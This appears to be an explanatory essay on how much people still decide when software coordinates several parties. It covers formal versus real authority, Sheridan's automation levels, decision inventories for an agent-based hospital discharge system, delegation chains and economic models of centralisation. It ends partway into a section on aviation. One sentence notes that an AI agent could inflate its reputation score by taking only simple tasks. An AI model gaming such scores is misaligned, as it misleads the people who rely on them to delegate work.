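# Human discretion in AI-mediated coordination: allocating decisions, evidence of displacement, and audit

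## What human discretion means when software coordinates several parties

In AI-mediated coordination, software proposes, negotiates or sets the joint actions of two or more parties. A party is a person or organisation whose interests the arrangement affects and who has some say in it. Dispatchers, brokers, secretaries and managers did this work long before software and still do much of it, but programs now draft staff rotas, match drivers to passengers, book meetings and suggest how neighbours might split the cost of a fence. People who build these programs or are affected by them will want to know how much the people involved still decide. The terms for answering that question come mostly from law, economics and control-room engineering.

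Coordination is usually defined as managing the interdependencies between activities that serve a goal. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) takes this definition from a theory that Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston published in 1990. One activity may need another's output before it can start, two activities may draw on the same resource, or they may have to happen at related times. The definition leaves out what each actor wants. It covers getting everyone to drive on the same side of the road, but Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen use the term "cooperation" for getting an impatient driver to stay there when he would rather overtake. Discretion becomes contentious when people share an arrangement but not all their aims.

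### Three places for the software

One system can allocate among all the parties. In ride-hailing, for example, a platform matches drivers with passengers in real time, using location and timing, and raises the price when cars are scarce. Neither the passenger nor the driver sees the other matches the platform could have made.

In some cases, each party has its own software agent. For example, two colleagues who need to meet for an hour can let their calendar assistants exchange free slots until both accept one. The colleagues do most of their deciding beforehand, through standing instructions such as "nothing before ten." These are limits or preferences that a person sets in advance, and the software may act within them without asking again.

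Software can also mediate, proposing terms that people then accept or reject for themselves. For example, separated parents tell an app which holiday weeks each would like with the children, and the app suggests a split, which is meant to take effect only once both accept. If the app treats two days of silence as acceptance, it has moved some way towards allocating the weeks itself.

### Discretion and its neighbours

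The best-known definition of discretion comes from *Discretionary Justice* (1969) by Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law who distrusted discretion. Davis wrote that public officers have discretion when the "effective limits" on their power leave them a choice among courses of action or inaction. Effective limits are the ones that hold in practice, so a police officer who can let a speeding driver go has discretion to do so whether or not the rules allow it. By the same definition, a worker whose contract lets her refuse a shift lacks discretion if her app gives her no way to refuse.

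In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the belt of restriction around it. He distinguished two weak senses of the word from a strong one. In one weak sense, people have discretion when applying a standard takes judgement, as when a sergeant ordered to pick his five most experienced men has to work out who they are. In the other, they have discretion when nobody has the authority to review and reverse their decision. In the strong sense, they have discretion when no standard from above governs the decision. A sergeant told to pick any five men has strong discretion over which men he picks, though others may still call his choice stupid or unfair.

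Having the final say can matter a great deal even when nobody is persuaded. In *Prosecutorial discretion in international criminal justice*, C. J. Davis (2022) recounts how judges at the International Criminal Court asked the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, to reconsider her refusal to open an investigation. She reconsidered and refused again. The judges found that her reconsideration had not been genuine, but they did not ask a second time because the law left the boundary between her powers and theirs unclear.

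Dworkin's distinction applies to software. If a company tells a shop manager to staff Saturdays with her most experienced people, she has weak discretion, and a program with good records may apply that standard better than she does. If she may staff Saturdays as she likes, she has strong discretion. A program that takes over this job needs a rule for ranking one rota above another, so whoever builds it has to supply a standard where the company had set none, often without noticing that the company had left the choice open.

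C. J. Davis objects to the idea of discretion as a space between rules. If rules remove discretion because they steer the outcome, then anything else that steers the outcome must remove it too, and lawyers have no good reason to count only the rules. The thesis instead treats discretion as the act of reaching a reasoned decision about what to do. The objection is strong when applied to software. Even if no rule stops a manager from rewriting a rota of four hundred shifts, she may be unable to do so with ten minutes and a screen with a single green button. Kenneth Culp Davis's word "effective" can accommodate most of this objection if it is read to cover time, information and screen layout as well as law. Discretion, then, is a person's effective freedom to choose among courses of action, including refusing what the software proposes. This definition does not require the person to reason well,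 or at all.

Oversight, consent and presence in a process are each different from discretion. A supervisor who can only watch a system and halt it may have the right power for an emergency, but she has no say over which rota the staff work. People who accept terms of service have authorised an arrangement, often without any chance to alter it, and their agreement is weak evidence of who chose a later outcome. A click that a workflow requires before it will continue shows only that somebody was there. A better test of discretion is to ask what would have happened if that person had wanted something different, given the time and information she had.

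### Formal and real authority

At a supermarket with forty staff, a scheduling program produces the next week's rota every Thursday. Company policy says that the manager decides the rota, so she opens the file, signs it and returns to the tills. She holds formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. Here it lies with the program, or arguably with whoever configured it to keep overtime down. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced this distinction in 1997 to analyse organisations in which a superior may rubber-stamp what a better-informed subordinate recommends. Displacement occurs when real authority passes to software while formal authority stays with a person.

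Frequent agreement with the software does not establish that it has displaced a manager's discretion. A manager at another branch might read every rota, check it against what she knows of her staff, and sign because it is fine. Her override rate, the share of the software's proposals that she changes or refuses, would be zero, the same as that of her colleague who signs without looking. They would respond differently to a bad rota, but on most Thursdays the software doesn't propose one.

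Displacement can have more than one cause. A manager who signs the rota without reading it may have no discretion to use, because the file arrives five minutes before the deadline with no alternatives attached. Or she may have all afternoon and have stopped reading. More time and better information would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second. If the company changed its policy so that the rota took effect without a signature, "displacement" would be the wrong word, because nobody would still claim that the manager decides.

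Real authority and formal authority could lie with different people long before computers were involved. In 1980 the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about "street-level bureaucracy", the public services in which teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers deal with citizens face to face. Legislatures and agency heads hold the formal authority over policy. But these workers have too many cases, and rules too vague or too numerous, to do everything the policy asks, so they ration their time and invent routines that in effect become the policy citizens experience.

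A program that scores benefit claims can shift discretion from the caseworker back up to whoever designs the score. This need not be a loss. C. J. Davis reports that Kenneth Culp Davis blamed discretion for the greatest and most frequent injustices, citing favouritism and officials' emotions among the reasons. Anyone who wants to preserve a caseworker's discretion should explain what the caseworker does with it.

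### Levels of automation

By 1978, engineers had a scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined the operator's control as a function of the degree of automation. Its ten-level scale, when paraphrased, fits the supermarket rota fairly well.

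| Level | What the computer does | The rota |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The manager writes it by hand |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The program lists everyone free for each shift |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three candidate rotas |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows one rota, which she may ignore |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | She presses "publish" |
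| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It publishes on Friday at six unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It publishes and sends her a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | She can look the rota up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own criteria call for it | She hears about the weeks it flags |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The staff get the rota; she has no part in it |

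Moving from level 5 to level 6 in the table reverses the default, which is what happens if no person acts before a deadline. If the manager is absent, there is no rota at level 5, while at level 6 the program's rota takes effect.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. The usual complaint is that a single scale assumes every gain in automation takes some control from the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses part of this by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The supermarket might automate the collection of staff availability and the forecast of demand, and leave the choice of rota at level 3. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model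 as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warned that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. Automating one stage can also affect a person's decisions at another. A manager who chooses the rota freely, but from a forecast that puts twice as many customers on Saturday as will come, has much less discretion than the level of her own stage suggests.

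Proposing and deciding can also be separated. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task, as an alternative to giving each task wholly to a human or a machine. Its scheme treats generating options and selecting among them as separate functions. A manager who picks one of three rotas has discretion over those three but not over which rotas were listed. Discretion is limited in a similar way when software runs several steps in a row. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an economic model by Demirer and colleagues in which a person verifies only the last step of a chain of AI steps, so longer chains can reduce the amount of checking. But each added step is also another choice that nobody reviews on its own.

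For coordination, a division into three arrangements is often more useful than ten levels. In the first, software proposes and a person decides, which covers levels 2 to 5. In the second, software decides, as at levels 7 to 10, and at level 6 when nobody is monitoring the time allowed for a veto. In the third, a person proposes and software comments. The ten-level scale omits this arrangement because the computer supplies the options from level 2 upwards. For example, the manager commits to a view by drafting the rota before the program points out that Ben has worked four Saturdays in a row or that no one on Tuesday can open the pharmacy counter.

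### What several parties add

These ideas developed around one operator and one machine. A system at MIT in the late 1970s let an operator record a routine for a mechanical arm, such as taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, and take back control by pulling on a stick. Nobody else had a stake in how the arm moved, but when software coordinates several parties, someone besides the operator nearly always has a stake in what it does.

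Giving one party discretion creates uncertainty for another. If a father may reject the proposed holiday schedule up to the day before it starts, the mother cannot book a flight. His decision is a prerequisite of hers, in Malone and Crowston's terms, and each extra day he has to decide makes her wait a day longer. Similarly, a passenger waits a little longer when a driver declines a ride.

When people share a resource, overrides, or decisions that depart from what the software proposed, shift burdens among them. Suppose a manager overrides the schedule to give Ana Saturday off. The shop still needs a cashier, so Ben finds out on Friday evening that he is working. From the manager's perspective, discretion has worked as it should because a person saw a need that the program missed, but Ben had no part in the decision. In a system with several parties, the question "does a person decide?" is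 therefore incomplete unless it specifies which person and which decision.

Giving everyone a veto doesn't solve this, because large groups rarely agree unanimously. Suppose each of the forty staff could block the rota, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of finding a given week's rota acceptable. All forty would accept it only about 13 per cent of the time (0.95^40). Real staff are not independent, and many would put up with a poor week to avoid a fight, but the difficulty of getting unanimous agreement explains why groups accept defaults and deadlines that someone acting alone would find insulting.

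Defaults may bind everyone at once. If all of a firm's calendar assistants come set to take the earliest free slot, meetings fill everyone's mornings without anybody having chosen that. Sometimes a common default is just what the parties need, as with which side of the road to drive on. But a default may also persist only because it came first. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen observe that early implementations often become industry norms despite being suboptimal. An employee who changes her own setting gains little while everyone else's assistants keep booking the mornings.

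### The person left to watch

Giving a decision to a person does not guarantee that she will make it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when correct contrary information is available. For example, a program schedules Ana during her leave, and the manager publishes the rota even though she walks past the staffroom calendar showing that leave every morning. Researchers call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, the program fails to flag a problem, such as an unstaffed pharmacy counter, and the person misses it too because she has come to rely on the flag.

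In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of why such a job is hard. Designers automate most of the work and leave operators responsible for the tasks they could not automate. Operators therefore stop practising the skills those tasks need and spend the day monitoring, which is exhausting. They then need more training than before, for interventions that are rare and crucial. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators great responsibility and very little to do. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) still judged that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society continues to hold them responsible for the result. It also cited research that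 favours keeping operators aware of the sub-tasks a machine performs for them.

All of this concerns the control of machinery, and applying it to rotas and holiday weeks takes some inference. One difference is the skill involved. A manager who negotiated shifts herself learned who could swap with whom, who was caring for a parent, and who would agree to a change but resent it. She would need that knowledge to spot a bad rota, and she gained it by doing the work that the program now does.

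## Listing the decisions the system makes

Before anyone can say which decisions people should keep, somebody has to list the decisions. This is hard because many of the choices in a coordinated arrangement never look like choices. For example, somebody may have typed a number into a settings page two years ago, or a program may have dropped nine of twelve options before anyone saw them. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that teams building AI agents (programs that plan and act in other systems over many steps) bury such choices in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime policies. Their paper belongs to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that specifies what a system has to do. They use "delegated-autonomy boundary" to mean the decisions about what people may hand to a system, how much authority goes with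 it, who oversees it and how control comes back.

A decision inventory is a list of these choices, drawn up by following a real case.

### Following one case from start to finish

Pick a case that has finished, such as one week's rota or one family's holiday schedule. Trace it back to whoever set the objective, and forward to the last point at which a party could still change the arrangement or leave it. Prompts, settings, timers and logs supply part of the story, and the people who were there supply the rest. Wherever the case could have gone another way, add a row. For the separated parents whose app divides the holiday weeks, the rows would cover at least these choices:

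1. The objective and its weights. The app might aim for equal days or for few handovers, and somebody decided how much a birthday counts.
2. The options shown. The parents may see three splits out of hundreds.
3. How the app represents each party's wishes. A father who would "rather not" have the first week may have only "yes" and "no" to choose from.
4. The proposal, including who sees it first.
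5. Acceptance, including whether silence counts.
6. Exceptions, such as a cancelled flight.
7. Later revision, both of this schedule and of the app's rules.
8. Exit. One parent may stop using the app, and somebody has to say what then happens to the weeks already agreed.

Each row should record who holds formal authority, who settles the choice in practice, the default, the time allowed, who bears the result and whether anyone can undo it. Most of the work is finding out who settles the choice in practice. If the software's choice would stand even when the person with formal authority wanted something else, the row should also record who can change the software's settings, because "the algorithm decided" leaves that person out.

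The list should include decisions made well before anyone presses "approve", as well as those made afterwards. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, divides a decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing covers the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Learning covers who interprets the outcome and updates the system. The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Executives probably know more about who is supposed to decide than about what happens in daily work, but the division is still useful for checking that a list covers what comes before and after the action.

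The list needs a cut-off, since software makes thousands of trivial choices in every case. A reasonable rule is to leave out any choice that no party could have had a reason to want made differently. For example, the list can omit the order in which a program reads two databases, unless the second overwrites the first.

### Choices that do not look like choices

Filtering is the clearest example of a decision the system makes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for how AI agents and people should hand tasks to one another. In it, a reputation score can filter the candidates for a task, so no person sees or rejects the workers who score below the threshold. The paper points out that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple tasks. If agents do this, the filter may remove the candidates who took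 hard tasks.

Ranking can have the same effect. If a clinic has forty free appointments and the screen shows five, the ranking determines which five a patient considers.

Summaries remove information rather than options. In the framework, an agent that passes work to a second agent monitors that agent and sends a signed report back up the chain, which might include a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. A reader can use the signature to check who wrote the report, but not to find out what the writer left out.

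A timeout can settle a matter without anyone acting. Tomašev and colleagues suggest contracts that automatically pass a task to a backup agent if the first agent misses a deadline. They also suggest treating finished work as successful unless whoever ordered it challenges it within a set period and posts a bond matching the worker's.

The wording of the options also changes the question, even if the buttons do the same things. Choosing between "Approve discharge" and "Delay discharge" is different from choosing between "Leave on Thursday" and "Leave on Friday". The people who write a question may not control how it looks. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, lets a server ask the user for structured input. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, notes that the client program controls how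 the request is presented, while the user may accept, reject or cancel it.

The review also describes how often agents delegate back to people, asking them to supply missing information, give approval, or accept responsibility for a judgement. Somebody has to decide when the agent should ask. If a program consults a person only when its confidence is low, it decides all the other cases itself.

### A hospital discharge

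Arora and colleagues' main example is a system that prepares patients to leave an acute hospital ward. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, divides the work among three agents. The medication agent reconciles the patient's electronic health record with pharmacy records. The payer-and-scheduling agent deals with insurers' authorisation portals and outpatient booking systems, and the discharge agent drafts the instructions the patient takes home. The orchestrator passes any conflicts between their outputs to clinical staff.

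The first choice in this case is whether to use agents at all. Arora and colleagues want teams to complete an "Agency Justification Record" before they choose an architecture. Teams test the task against six criteria, including steps that can't be specified in advance, actions across several systems, and risk that the team can contain. The discharge system meets all six. A proposed code-review agent fails four, so the verdict is to use a simpler program. Teams must also record beforehand what gain would justify the added complexity. For the discharge system, the threshold is a reduction of at least 20 per cent in discharge delays and medication reconciliation errors over 90 patient episodes.

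The paper also lists irreversible or high-stakes actions as grounds for rejecting an agent, however many criteria the task meets. Sending a sick person home is surely high-stakes. The discharge system appears to avoid rejection because a clinician has to sign before anything becomes final, so the argument for building it depends on her reading what she signs. Arora and colleagues cite research which found that human oversight included in a system's design is often missing when the system is used.

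An "Agentic Delegation Policy" then sorts the system's actions into tiers. The agents may read charts, compare medication lists and retrieve schedules on their own. They may flag discrepancies and draft instructions, which go to a clinician. They may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

The table below lists the decisions this policy involves for an invented patient, Rosa, who is 78 and lives alone. The system is preparing to send her home on Thursday, but she would rather leave on Friday, when her son can collect her. Details in italics come from Arora and colleagues, and everything in plain type is added for illustration.

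| Choice | Formal authority | Who settles it in practice | If nobody acts | Time allowed | Who bears the result | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Hospital management | Whoever wrote the criteria: *discrepancies resolved or escalated, discharge complete, clinician's sign-off* | The criteria stand | No limit | Rosa, ward staff, people waiting for beds | For later patients |
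| How Rosa's wishes enter the system | Rosa | A nurse, using a form with no space for "Friday" | "No preference" | Until Wednesday evening | Rosa and her son | Until she leaves |
| Which differences between medication lists matter | Pharmacist | *The medication agent, comparing lists without review* | An unflagged difference stays | None, since nobody hears of it | Rosa | Only before she takes a wrong dose |
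| Which follow-up appointments appear | Rosa and the clinic | The payer-and-scheduling agent, *retrieving schedules without review* and ranking them by date | The earliest slot | 30 minutes | Rosa | By rebooking, perhaps weeks later |
| What to do when the insurer won't cover a prescribed drug | *Clinician* | *Clinician, once the orchestrator escalates the conflict* | Rosa stays on the ward | *N attempts before escalation* | Rosa and the insurer | By changing the prescription |
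| What the take-home instructions say | *Clinician* | *The software drafts them*; she edits if she has time | *Nothing goes to the patient* | Until noon | Rosa and her son | By telephone, if someone spots the error |
| Whether Rosa leaves | *Clinician* | Clinician, or the software if she signs unread | *No discharge* | Until noon | Rosa and the next patient | Partly, by readmission |
| When to give up on missing chart data | Hospital management | A timer | *The system stops* | *Two hours* | Rosa, who waits | Yes |
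| Whether to take the case out of the system | *Clinician, by override* | Clinician, if she knows how | The software carries on | Until she signs | Rosa | Yes |
| Whether to install a new model | *Clinical sign-off, after regression tests* | The supplier, who picks the date | The old model stays | 30 days | Later patients | By rolling back |

Rosa bears the result of nine of the ten decisions listed and makes none of them. Arora and colleagues name patients as primary stakeholders alongside clinicians, but none of their criteria for success depends on the patient agreeing to go. In their example, a clinician can stop the system by overriding it, but the patient has no equivalent. The example may omit this because it is short, and a real hospital would have its own rules on consent, but an inventory should identify the gap before the software goes live.

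The policy has another gap. The agents may retrieve schedules without review, but no tier includes booking an appointment or sending a request to an insurer, though these seem central to the payer-and-scheduling agent's job. If nobody assigns these actions to a tier, a programmer will decide whether the agent can take them by giving it write access or withholding it.

The time limits need the same scrutiny. Arora and colleagues observe that "keep trying" is a requirements decision, and that omitting stop conditions often causes runaway behaviour. Their example fixes two hours for missing chart data but leaves the number of attempts before escalation as N. If N is large, the clinician might hear about Rosa's uncovered drug after the pharmacy has shut instead of at breakfast. When a case exceeds its time limit, the orchestrator transfers the context to the on-call clinician, who knows only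 what the transfer includes.

Nobody has yet shown that writing such a policy improves a discharge. Arora and colleagues developed their framework in consultation with two senior practitioners, one from healthcare, and say the next step is to validate it empirically.

### Passing authority down a chain

The payer-and-scheduling agent might pass the booking to an outside service that uses its own agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. In their framework, an agent that passes on part of a task may grant only the permissions that part requires, so the booking service might see Rosa's postcode and the free slots but not her diagnosis. The framework also allows for separate permissions to grant permissions, because an agent that is competent to use a permission may not be fit to judge who else should have it.

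Liability moves up the chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B to C, and C's mistake costs A money, A claims against B. B can't avoid liability by blaming C, but it can seek recourse from C. B has to check C's work, and A then checks B's own work and that B verified C's.

This arrangement works less well in long chains, because an ordinary user cannot audit the fifth subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything downstream or halt and ask the human principal for new authority. They also warn of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that people or agents carry out without critical thought. A request can pass every check along a chain and still be wrong for this patient. If a clinician then signs without being able to see how the clinic was chosen, she may be in what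 the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person without meaningful control takes the blame.

An inventory therefore also needs to record, at each handover, the permissions passed on and the person or organisation that answers for the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents post financial stakes and hold one another to contracts, but someone has to put up the money, and the inventory should name them. MIT CISR reports that One New Zealand, a telecommunications company with more than fifty AI agents in early 2026, deploys no agent without a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance leader in the AI team developed it and looked after it day to day. An inventory that recorded only the chief financial officer would miss the person best placed to change what the agent does.

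*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal and measures no effects, so it is more useful for identifying what to look for in a delegation chain than for showing what would make one safe.

### Many programs and many people

Ride-hailing doesn't fit a chain very well. In *When Algorithms Delegate to Humans*, Stelmaszak, Möhlmann and Sørensen (2025) used patent data and interviews with drivers and passengers to study how many algorithms delegate to many people at Uber. They call the pattern "distributed delegation" and divide it into appraisal, distribution and coordination, each of them "collective" and "hybrid". A collective of algorithms delegates using inputs from many people. They found that the algorithms can't delegate without these inputs, which they present as a challenge to theories that algorithms have unprecedented autonomy from humans.

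"The software matches a driver to a passenger" may be too coarse for one row of the inventory. One passenger's rating last month and another driver's refusal a minute ago might both affect who gets the next ride, though neither person thought they were allocating anything. An inventory should record such inputs without counting them as discretion. A driver's phone may report his location all day, and the matching may depend heavily on it, but reporting his location gives him no say over his next passenger.

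The sources also have limits. A patent describes what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what its app does, and drivers and passengers can describe only the parts of the app they see.

### How an inventory goes wrong

An easy mistake is to list only the approval screens. In Rosa's case, that list would include the instructions, the signature and perhaps the uncovered drug, but omit the missing "Friday" on the form and the unflagged difference between medication lists. The system would look firmly under human control because a clinician has formal authority over every item listed.

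Another mistake is to compile the list from the policy document alone. Every row then shows the person named in the policy as the one who decides in practice. If the two never differ, probably nobody asked the staff who actually makes each decision.

A smooth case will also mislead, because it doesn't include the two-hour stop or the handover to the on-call clinician. A second case is worth following, preferably one that somebody complained about.

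Even a good inventory goes out of date. At One New Zealand, marketing teams review the customer groups that an agent selects before they launch a campaign, and MIT CISR expects that they may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows. Teams there that began by delegating content creation to agents are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end. Decisions can shift to agents in this way without anyone explicitly agreeing to transfer them. An inventory therefore needs a date, and somebody should redo it whenever a model, a threshold or a deadline changes.

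## Choosing which decisions people should keep

Once a designer has listed the decisions, somebody has to choose which are reserved, meaning that software may not settle them. One tempting rule is to always give the decision to the better decision-maker. Under this rule, if the scheduling program makes better rotas than the supermarket manager, the program should settle the rota.

The rule assumes that everyone agrees on what makes one rota better than another, and that people know and report the same things no matter who decides. Either assumption can easily fail when software coordinates several parties.

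### Seven criteria

| Criterion | Reason to leave the decision with people | Reason to give it to software |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | They know something relevant that they can't easily enter into the system | The relevant facts are in the data, or no one person could gather them |
| Conflicting interests | Someone has to choose whose interests give way | The parties have agreed on a rule but don't trust each other to apply it |
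| Need for joint action | One party's choice costs the others little | Choices that don't match do damage |
| Speed | Waiting is cheap | The choice is due before a person could understand it |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo the result | People can spot and correct a mistake cheaply |
| Accountability | Someone will have to justify the result to those who bear it | A known rule with a named owner is justification enough |
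| Value of taking part | People care about making the choice themselves | They regard it as a chore |

These criteria often conflict. Sending Rosa home from hospital is hard to reverse, which favours having a person decide carefully, but another patient is waiting for her bed, which favours a quick decision. The table also doesn't specify which person should decide. When separated parents disagree about Christmas, their conflict is a reason not to let the app decide, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the father alone.

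Reversibility affects when people should decide as well as whether they should. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and a superior can stop the project later at some loss, but does so only when the project is bad enough to justify that loss. A shop could treat small rota changes this way, publishing them at once and correcting the few that cause trouble. But a change that the manager can easily reverse may be irreversible for a cashier who has already paid a babysitter, so the designer needs to consider what each party would lose from a reversal.

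Accountability is a weaker reason for human control when one person answers for too much. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal specialists that directors and parent companies should be more liable if they are involved in fewer activities. Someone supervising three decisions could have looked into each of them, but someone supervising four hundred probably approved most of them unread, so making her responsible for one more adds little accountability.

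### Knowledge depends on who decides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal (such as a head office) and an agent (such as a shop manager) can choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither party would choose one without knowing more. Each party can try to find out what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each party's probability rises with its effort.

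The principal and the agent may have different favourites. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, while the agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a fraction that measures how well their aims match. A similar fraction, β, measures what the agent gets from the principal's favourite.

A principal with formal authority picks her favourite option when she is informed. If only the agent is informed, she approves his proposal because it is better than doing nothing. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. She follows the agent's proposal only when he is informed and she isn't, so the more she investigates, the less incentive he has to investigate.

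If a principal gives an agent formal authority over a decision, the agent gets his way whenever he is informed. He therefore investigates more and she investigates less. She also no longer gets her way when both are informed and disagree.

Handing over authority can raise or lower her expected gain, as an invented example shows. Suppose α and β are both 0.7, her effort reduces her gain by B × E², and his effort reduces his gain by 0.625 × e² times the value of his own favourite. When she hands over authority, his chance of being informed rises from 56 to 72 per cent, and hers falls from 31 to 14 per cent. Her expected gain, net of effort, rises from 0.48B to 0.52B. But if α and β are only 0.3, handing over authority lowers it from 0.32B to 0.24B, because he uses what he learns for purposes she doesn't share.

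Software makes information easier for a principal to get. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal who is already very well informed should keep authority, since the agent's initiative matters little to her. This is a good argument for letting a program with excellent sales data set the number of cashiers. But the manager then has almost no reason to find out what the data omit, such as a street festival outside, and the store may be badly staffed as a result.

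In 2020, Athey, Bryan and Gans applied this reasoning to AI in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a principal can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choice is better aligned with what she wants, but she may also need the person to put effort into learning what the options are worth. If she wants that effort, she is more likely to give the person authority, and she may invest less in making the AI reliable or adopt one that may be biased. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on the model (2020) compared the danger of relying on an AI system to people falling asleep at the wheel.

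Choosing a less reliable AI makes sense within the model because the person's knowledge then affects the outcome more often. It would be bad advice for a hospital, where the errors would harm patients. Reserving some decisions for staff is a safer way to give them a reason to stay informed. The model is theoretical, so it can't show how much less effort a real manager would make.

Who holds authority also affects what information people share. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may withhold information that would help her overrule him. An independent agent doesn't have this reason to withhold it, because he can't be overruled. For example, a cashier who could work Sundays in an emergency may not tell the scheduling app, because she suspects it would then schedule her every Sunday.

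### A two-party calculation

The following example is invented and much simplified. Two shops in a chain share a delivery van, and each chooses how far to move its opening hour from the standard time. Shop i chooses the shift a_i, while θ_i is the shift that would suit its customers best. Each shop's loss is

(a_i − θ_i)² + δ(a_1 − a_2)²

The first term is the penalty for opening at the wrong time for local customers. The second is the penalty for the two shops opening at different times, weighted by δ. The local conditions, θ_1 and θ_2, are independent with mean zero and variance 4, so each shop's ideal opening time is typically about two hours from the standard.

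If each shop follows its own condition, the first term disappears. The expected squared difference between the shops is 4 + 4 = 8, so each loses 8δ on average. If head office fixes both shifts at zero, the second term disappears and each shop loses 4. The two rules are equally good when 8δ = 4, or δ = 0.5. The shops do better following their own conditions when δ is lower than this, and sharing a common time when it is higher.

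Both rules are crude. A shop that knows only its own condition could move part of the way to its ideal shift, choosing θ_i/(1 + δ). If both shops do this, they do better than under either crude rule at every positive δ. Software that can observe both conditions does better still by keeping the average of the two ideal shifts and dividing the gap between them by 1 + 4δ. If the ideal shifts are +3 and −1 hours and δ is 0.5, the software sets the actual shifts at about +1.7 and +0.3. Under this rule, each shop's expected loss is 8δ/(1 + 4δ).

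| δ | Each follows its own condition | Both fixed at zero | Each moves part of the way | Software observes both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.22 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 16.00 | 4.00 | 3.56 | 1.78 |

The last column is the strongest case for central software, but it depends on having the right data. Till records show how many customers came at eight, when the shop was open, but not how many would have come at seven. The software may have to rely on estimates from the managers, who have reason to slant them.

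*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) analyses this problem with the same loss function. Two division managers each know their own local conditions. Each manager gives weight λ to their own division's results and 1 − λ to the other's, where λ runs from a half (no bias) to 1 (complete selfishness). Either a neutral head office hears reports from both managers and makes both decisions, or the managers talk to each other and then decide separately.

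When head office decides, it compromises between the two, so a manager who wants to open three hours late has reason to ask for more. With δ at 0.5, a completely selfish manager would like head office to believe that his ideal shift is a third larger than it is, or four hours instead of three. Head office expects this and discounts what he tells it. In equilibrium, he can credibly convey only a range containing his true condition, and the ranges widen as conditions become more extreme.

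Their formulas assume that every condition within fixed limits is equally likely. For the two shops at δ = 0.5, they imply that selfish reporting raises the loss under central control from 1.33 to 1.54 per shop. If the selfish managers talk and then decide for themselves, the loss is 1.64, slightly more than under central control. But if each manager gives his own shop a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, the loss is 1.39 when the managers decide and 1.41 under central control. Managers who keep their decisions but can't talk lose more than 2, so in this example talking matters more than who decides.

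Alonso and colleagues show that central control works better only when managers are biased enough and coordination matters enough. If λ, which measures the managers' bias, is above a half but below 17/28 (about 0.61), the managers do better without head office however high δ, the importance of coordination, becomes, though their advantage shrinks towards zero as δ grows without limit. Under central control, as δ rises, head office pays less attention to local reports and the managers exaggerate more. When the managers deal directly with each other, a higher δ makes them listen more closely, so they have less reason to exaggerate.

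Part of this result may not apply to software. Alonso and colleagues assume that head office can't commit in advance to how it will use the reports. They note that in models where it can, centralised organisations always perform at least as well as decentralised ones. An operator could publish a rule for combining the shops' reports and bind itself to it. This works only if the managers believe the rule will stay in place, and they have little reason to believe that if the company adjusts its settings whenever it likes.

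Software can also pass information between people without making the decision for them. Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors, where Alfred Sloan set up a General Technical Committee in 1923 so that engineers from different divisions could exchange ideas. The division managers kept their authority. A program that showed each shop manager the other's plans before she chose her hours would do much the same.

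### Two cases from aviation

Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The units on the two aircraft exchange signals to coordinate opposite manoeuvres. Which aircraft climbs usually matters less than making sure they don't both climb or both descend.

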